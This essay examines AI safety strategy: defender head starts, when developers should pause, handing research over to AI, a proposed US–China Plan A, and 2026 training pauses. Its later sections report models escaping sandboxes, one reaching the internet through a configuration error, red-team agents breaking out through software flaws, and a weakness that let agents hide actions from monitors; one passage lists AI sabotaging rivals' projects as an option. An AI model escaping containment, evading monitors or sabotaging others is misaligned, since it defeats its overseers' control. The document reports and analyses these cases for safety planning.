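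Forethought argues that small gains could still matter a great deal, because they can make a remedy arrive before the danger it addresses instead of after. How likely this is depends on how close together the two would otherwise arrive. Suppose people expect a remedy two months after the danger, give or take six months (one standard deviation). The remedy has about a 37% chance of coming first, and bringing it forward by three months raises the chance to 57%. If people expect the remedy two years after the danger, the same three months make almost no difference to which comes first, although they would still shorten the dangerous period.

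Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) discusses how the effort could be wasted. Companies might have done the same work anyway, AI might soon make it trivially easy, or a new kind of system might make it irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Good datasets are a safer choice than scaffolding for one model, because they are more likely to remain useful when the model changes. Forethought also recommends aiming for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict.

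Some safety tools would speed up AI development in general, which could shorten the window. A tool for negotiation has little to do with building stronger models, so Forethought expects its effect on the pace of AI to be very small. Automating safety research could have a larger effect, because methods that automate one kind of research may help to automate another. A planner should subtract the value of any time lost from the value of having the tool early.

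Forethought still prefers speeding up remedies to slowing down dangers, because one group can build a tool without anyone's permission, whereas if it declines to build something dangerous, someone else may build it. This is a good reason for a small organisation to start with tools, but a weaker one for governments, which can impose limits on everyone within their borders.

The same reasoning applies to broader changes. Forethought's essay on which kind of transformative AI will come first suggests that better AI for forecasting, judgement and cooperation should ideally spread before an intelligence explosion, so that people have better tools when they face it. But AI built into the platforms where people get their information could also mislead them on a large scale. Spreading these tools early helps only if they are trustworthy, so people first need ways to measure that.

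### Giving defenders a head start

In cybersecurity, an AI that finds a weakness in a program can help one person repair it and another exploit it. The developer can't make the defensive ability arrive before the offensive one, but it can choose who uses the model first.

Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. Such a release is meant to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a similarly strong tool.

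If everyone else gets the model soon after the defenders do, the defenders have only a short head start in using it at all. But if the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, approved defenders keep an advantage in that area until someone gets around the refusals, steals the model or releases an equally capable one without such limits. The developer can only partly control when that happens.

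How much a head start achieves also depends on how quickly people can make and install repairs. Suppose defenders find every serious weakness on the first day, and each repair takes two months on average to reach users, with the same chance of arriving on any given day if it hasn't already. A one-week head start would protect users from about 11% of the weaknesses, and a six-month head start from about 95%. A model that found weaknesses faster wouldn't change these figures, because the delay comes from writing, checking and installing the repairs. A company planning such a release should therefore have people ready to do that work before it gives defenders the model.

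## Where to slow down and how much lead time to keep

A developer that gives defenders a head start holds back a model it has already built. It can gain more time for safety work by delaying the next model, but only for as long as its lead allows. It therefore has to decide at what level of capability to stop and how much of its lead to keep for later.

### Inside the window or before it

Carlsmith argues that developers who can slow down for only a limited time should do so while AI is useful for safety research and can still be overseen. If they pause earlier, people have to do most of the safety research during the pause themselves, and if they pause later, they have to work with AIs that could disempower humanity.

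The timing of a pause could matter a lot, going by Greenblatt's rough formula for the speed-up of safety research, given earlier. A three-month pause produces three months of progress at the normal pace if AI contributes nothing, almost six months at the opening marker, and about 15 months once AI outperforms people at coding. But these figures include research that nobody has checked. If human review is the limit, a later pause produces little more usable work than an early one, and its main advantage is that people can study more capable models.

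Carlsmith doesn't think his argument settles the question, because using some of the budget for restraint early may make it larger. Governments and companies that slow down early practice forming coalitions, start building the systems they need for inspections, and make further limits seem politically possible. They might then manage a longer pause inside the window than if they had saved all their restraint for it. He also worries that plans to use AI for safety could give companies cover for dangerous development and distract them from restraint. That is a reason to doubt a company's promise to slow down at the last moment, since the company gets credit for caution immediately but nobody can test the promise until the company has the most to lose by keeping it.

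When to slow down depends largely on who is doing it. A company acting alone has good reason to wait, because if it pauses early while its rivals carry on, it uses up lead that it will need later. Governments have good reason to start early if they can agree on a small limit, since none of them loses ground to the others and the inspectors they train will still be there when the window opens.

### The roadmap's default

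Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, which they call a very rough draft, gives a default for a company with a short lead.

| Phase | When it starts | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | Gets ready while AI is too weak to transform safety work or threaten humanity's survival |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI speeds up AI research labour about threefold | Guards against scheming and gets as much safety work out of AI as it can |
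| Pause | AI reaches the least capability at which handoff could work | Stops raising general capability and makes its AI fit for handoff |
| After handoff | People hand over to AI | Leaves strategy and the building of successors to AI |

The company stops making its AI more capable at the start of the third phase. By then, its AI speeds up safety research more than weaker AI would, and the company can study the kind of AI it will hand over to. More capable AI would add danger and isn't needed for handoff. This reasoning depends on countermeasures keeping the risk fairly low until then.

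Greenblatt and Larsen give several reasons to slow down earlier. Countermeasures may stop working before AI is capable enough for handoff, although with so short a lead the two would accept some of that risk to save time for later. A company with an unusually long lead can stop sooner and still have enough time left. Poor security can also mean that a company loses almost none of its lead by slowing down early. If China's progress comes mostly from stolen American models and methods, American companies that slow down also slow China, so they might as well go no faster than China would by itself.

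A company might also have reason to build more capable AI before handing over. This would help if people could still control the AI and the research was held back by a lack of better ideas. Greenblatt and Larsen think the research is more likely to be held back by the time people need to understand it, in which case smarter AI wouldn't speed it up. A company might have a reliable way to prevent scheming at higher capability levels, or might need stronger AI for something other than handoff, such as brain emulation. A safety team that can't stop its company from racing ahead may have to work with more capable AI than it would have chosen.

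The stopping point will be hard to recognise because Larsen gives such a wide range for how much AI will be speeding up research by then. A company in doubt should stop early and accept some loss of research speed, because if it stops too late, oversight may already have failed.

Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect companies to follow this plan. They think companies will raise capability too quickly but put off a deliberate handoff too long, because people will want to stay involved. People would then lose track of the work without having decided to hand it over.

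The leading company could also stop and let itself be overtaken. It could put everything into safety research, give the results to whichever company moved ahead, and show governments that it took the danger seriously enough to give up its lead. Greenblatt and Larsen think this might look obviously right in hindsight, but they doubt that a chief executive would agree to it. The new leader might also make poor use of the research.

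### What AI needs after handoff

The company shouldn't use up its whole lead on the pause, because after handoff the AI needs time to align its successors before careless rivals catch up. Dealing with those rivals also takes time, whether by sharing an alignment method that needs few resources, staying ahead of them, helping to bring about regulation, or sabotaging their projects.

In his Redwood Research essay on deferring to AIs, Greenblatt argues that the AI needn't be perfect when people hand over to it. If it is aligned, wise and competent enough, it will make its successors better in all these respects, and they will do the same for theirs. He says such AIs are in a "basin of good deference". They would still accept correction from people, and people would still make the decisions about humanity's long-run values.

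If, in the basin, the risk of a generation of AI going wrong starts at 5% and halves each time, there is a 91% chance that people can still trust the AI after five generations, and further generations barely lower that chance. If the risk stays at 5%, the chance after five generations is 77%. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but much less sure how hard it is to get into. Nobody can fully check whether an AI is doing a good job of making later handoffs go well.

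Staying in the basin takes extra work, which he compares with the work that goes into raising capability. If all research uses the same fixed stock of chips, then roughly

extra lead needed = (safety effort / capabilities effort) × time for capabilities research alone

Suppose four months of capabilities research would make the AI capable enough to stabilise the situation. Safety work would add one month if it takes a quarter as much effort as the capabilities research, and 40 months if it takes ten times as much. Greenblatt thinks both a negligible ratio and a tenfold one are possible. He expects the ratio to become small eventually, and the AI could also gain time, for instance by negotiating with rivals.

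Overall, he guesses that AI with a good start has a better than 90% chance of managing these risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, though he puts a question mark after the 90%. The guess assumes a good start, which is the hardest part and the purpose of the pause.

### Splitting a six-month lead

Greenblatt thinks that people probably won't know how much lead the AI will need after handoff and will have to guess. An invented example shows what the guess involves. Suppose a company with a six-month lead spends *x* months making its AI fit for handoff and keeps the rest. Let the summed risk be

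risk = 0.5e^(−*x*/3) + 0.5e^(−(6 − *x*))

The first term is the risk that the AI isn't fit for handoff. It starts at 50% and falls by 63% with every three months of work. The second is the risk that the AI runs out of time after the handoff, which falls by 63% with every month of lead time the company keeps.

| Months spent before handoff | Months kept | Risk of a bad start | Risk of too little time afterwards | Sum |
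|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 3.7 | 2.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The best choice is about 3.7 months of preparation. At that point, one more day would reduce the first risk by as much as it raised the second. Anything between three and four months is nearly as good. Spending the entire lead on preparation is slightly worse than spending none of it.

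The result depends most on how quickly each risk falls. If the AI needed three months of lead after handoff to get the benefit that one month gives here, the company should split its time equally, and the risk would be 0.37.

The example also assumes more risk after handoff than Greenblatt does. With one month kept, the second risk is 18%, while his guess implies less than 10%. If we scale the second term down so that it is 10% with one month kept, the best choice is to spend 4.1 months, for a total risk of 0.17. Spending five months and keeping one would then be only slightly worse, at 0.19. So one month may be enough if Greenblatt is right, but a company that relied on his figure when it was wrong would take a much larger risk than it had to.

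The formula treats the two risks as separate, but a better start should also reduce the time the AI needs later, which is a reason to spend more of the lead before handoff. Uncertainty about the length of the lead is a reason to keep more of it for afterwards. If the lead is equally likely to be five or seven months, the best amount to spend before handoff falls from 3.7 months to about 3.4, because running out of time does more harm than having some left over.

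The best way to divide the lead also depends on its length. Under the original assumptions, three quarters of any additional month should go to preparation. A company with a lead of less than about five weeks should keep all of it for after handoff, though its risk would be very high whatever it did.

### Waiting for years

Handing over after a few months makes sense mainly for people who can't get more time. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes how governments might get much more time. The group calls it the least bad plan it knows of.

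In the plan Alexander describes on Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They then trace the existing chips and move them into licensed data centres that each side can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Both countries also set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together as fast as they safely can.

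Under Plan A, AI development stops in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people. Alexander describes a plan to spend about ten years at that level working on alignment and other problems, although in the scenario people trust AI enough to hand over some powers around 2040. In the meantime, safety depends mainly on countermeasures. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out of them would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the models do. The roadmap stops at a broadly similar level of capability, but for months instead of years.

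Waiting carries risks besides the collapse of the agreement. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible, and better AI might help prevent them. Alexander thinks a delay becomes too long once these dangers outweigh the remaining danger from AI, and he expects it to take decades to reach that point.

One reader objected that the plan seems to assume American leaders will believe by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and see it as inseparable from their rivalry with China. The reader thought a government that believed this would take over the AI companies instead of leaving them in private hands. This is a serious objection to the plan's details, but a less serious one to the delay itself, because a government that owned the companies could still make a deal with China.

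Another objection is that inspectors can count chips but can't track ideas for more efficient algorithms. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter argued that researchers who can publish freely will probably find a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. Defenders of the plan replied that it does try to slow progress in algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant added that if secrecy meant only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each could run dangerous AI without the other noticing.

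Some readers of Astral Codex Ten asked what happens if AI turns out less powerful than expected. A slowdown would then delay useful inventions for nothing. Alexander had conceded that if AI was only going to produce a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he was wrong about everything. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi recommends reading the scenario but doesn't endorse it.

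MIRI's proposed halt could last much longer, which would leave time for the human enhancement its leaders favour. *AI 2040* includes a shutdown as an alternative, Plan S, and one of its authors wrote that it might even be better than Plan A. In the discussion of Plan S, a supporter of human enhancement said the extra time should be used for that, because people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. The scenario's side replied that raising the intelligence of whole populations would be very unlikely even within 60 years. Enhancing only a few people could backfire, since some of them might race to build superintelligence.

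A long halt also needs an agreement that lasts. If the agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, as in the earlier example, it has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years and a 21% chance of lasting 30. Carlsmith expects a sustained global pause to be hard to achieve, so he puts a heavy burden of proof on any plan that relies on it alone. But he thinks restraint is still extremely important even if AI can do alignment research, because people will need all the time they can get if the problem is hard.

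The choice between these plans depends on how much a given delay improves the chance of solving alignment. If a few months of work by capable AI are nearly enough, a careful handoff is reasonable and a ten-year agreement adds little safety relative to its downsides. If alignment needs years of work at human-level AI, Plan A is much better. If neither people nor human-level AI can solve it in a decade, only a halt leaves time to try something else. Nobody has measured how much delay helps, and opinions differ enormously.

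The dispute over handoff has also become public. Critics have accused Anthropic of "Handoverism", a plan to build very powerful AI and then hand power to it. In *AI #196*, thezvi argues that Anthropic has no plan at all, and that if people can't avoid handing over power, perhaps they shouldn't build such AI. Amodei answered the accusations at length in November 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that the company stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

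A second pause followed in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI used the pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

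OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is only slightly reassuring, because the agents OpenAI worries about can do difficult things.

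In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research also found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

The September pause shows that even 11 days can be useful if a company has a specific job to do. But the job was security, which, like other countermeasures, does little to prepare for the time when AI can no longer be overseen.

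Anthropic's delay was longer. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the alignment of its models. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

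UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the time. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make the weights harder to steal, and it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei says they will make up for some of the lost time, but not all.

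He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but it would lengthen a two-year window by only about 6% and a six-month window by 25%. Those are upper limits, since smaller projects continue and rivals haven't stopped. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had also contrasted Amodei's calls for restraint with METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as the year before. At double speed, six months bring six extra months of progress at the old pace, and a six-week pause gives up three of those extra months.

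Some critics doubt that the delay means much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to investors, and it kept releasing new models throughout the autumn. The disclosure makes it more likely that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, but it doesn't show how much the delay costs Anthropic or what it achieves.

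Anthropic has given up more time before. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. But holding back a finished model delays only its use by others. Anthropic could still use Mythos to build its next model, whereas a delay in training postpones the next model itself.

### Calls for a slower pace

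In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for an extra year or two. A single company could hardly get that much time from its own lead. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports.

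Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing, and that even its safety standards are far too low.

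The second essay proposes American laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators with employee-like access. It also proposes two direct limits on speed. One would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The other would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, during which it may use the new model for safety and security research but not to make later models more capable.

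A fixed wait has more effect as AI speeds up. Suppose three successive models would take six, three and one months to build, for a total of ten months. A wait of 75 days before each would extend the total to about 17 and a half months, and the last step would take three and a half months instead of one. Waits of 14 days would add less than a month and a half in total. In practice, both waits would add less time than this, because a company could keep using its previous model for capabilities research during the wait.

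Anthropic's rule, a small example of restraint during this period, gives safety researchers two weeks with each new model before its capabilities researchers can use it. But the same experiment may serve both safety and capabilities research, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself how to classify each one. A law would need someone outside the company to decide.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have also called for guardrails, proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Earlier in November, OpenAI had suggested tracking the pace of AI by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and asked other companies to publish their figures. Regulators could use perplexity to compare companies, but they would miss any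 progress from reinforcement learning after pre-training.

The American government has done little to slow AI down. It agreed with China on a hotline for AI incidents. In September, Trump and the heads of leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends outside scrutiny similar to that of the evaluators Amodei wants. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has said that the United States won't slow AI down. Some senators called for action in November, but in early December the waiting period and the capability limits were still proposals.
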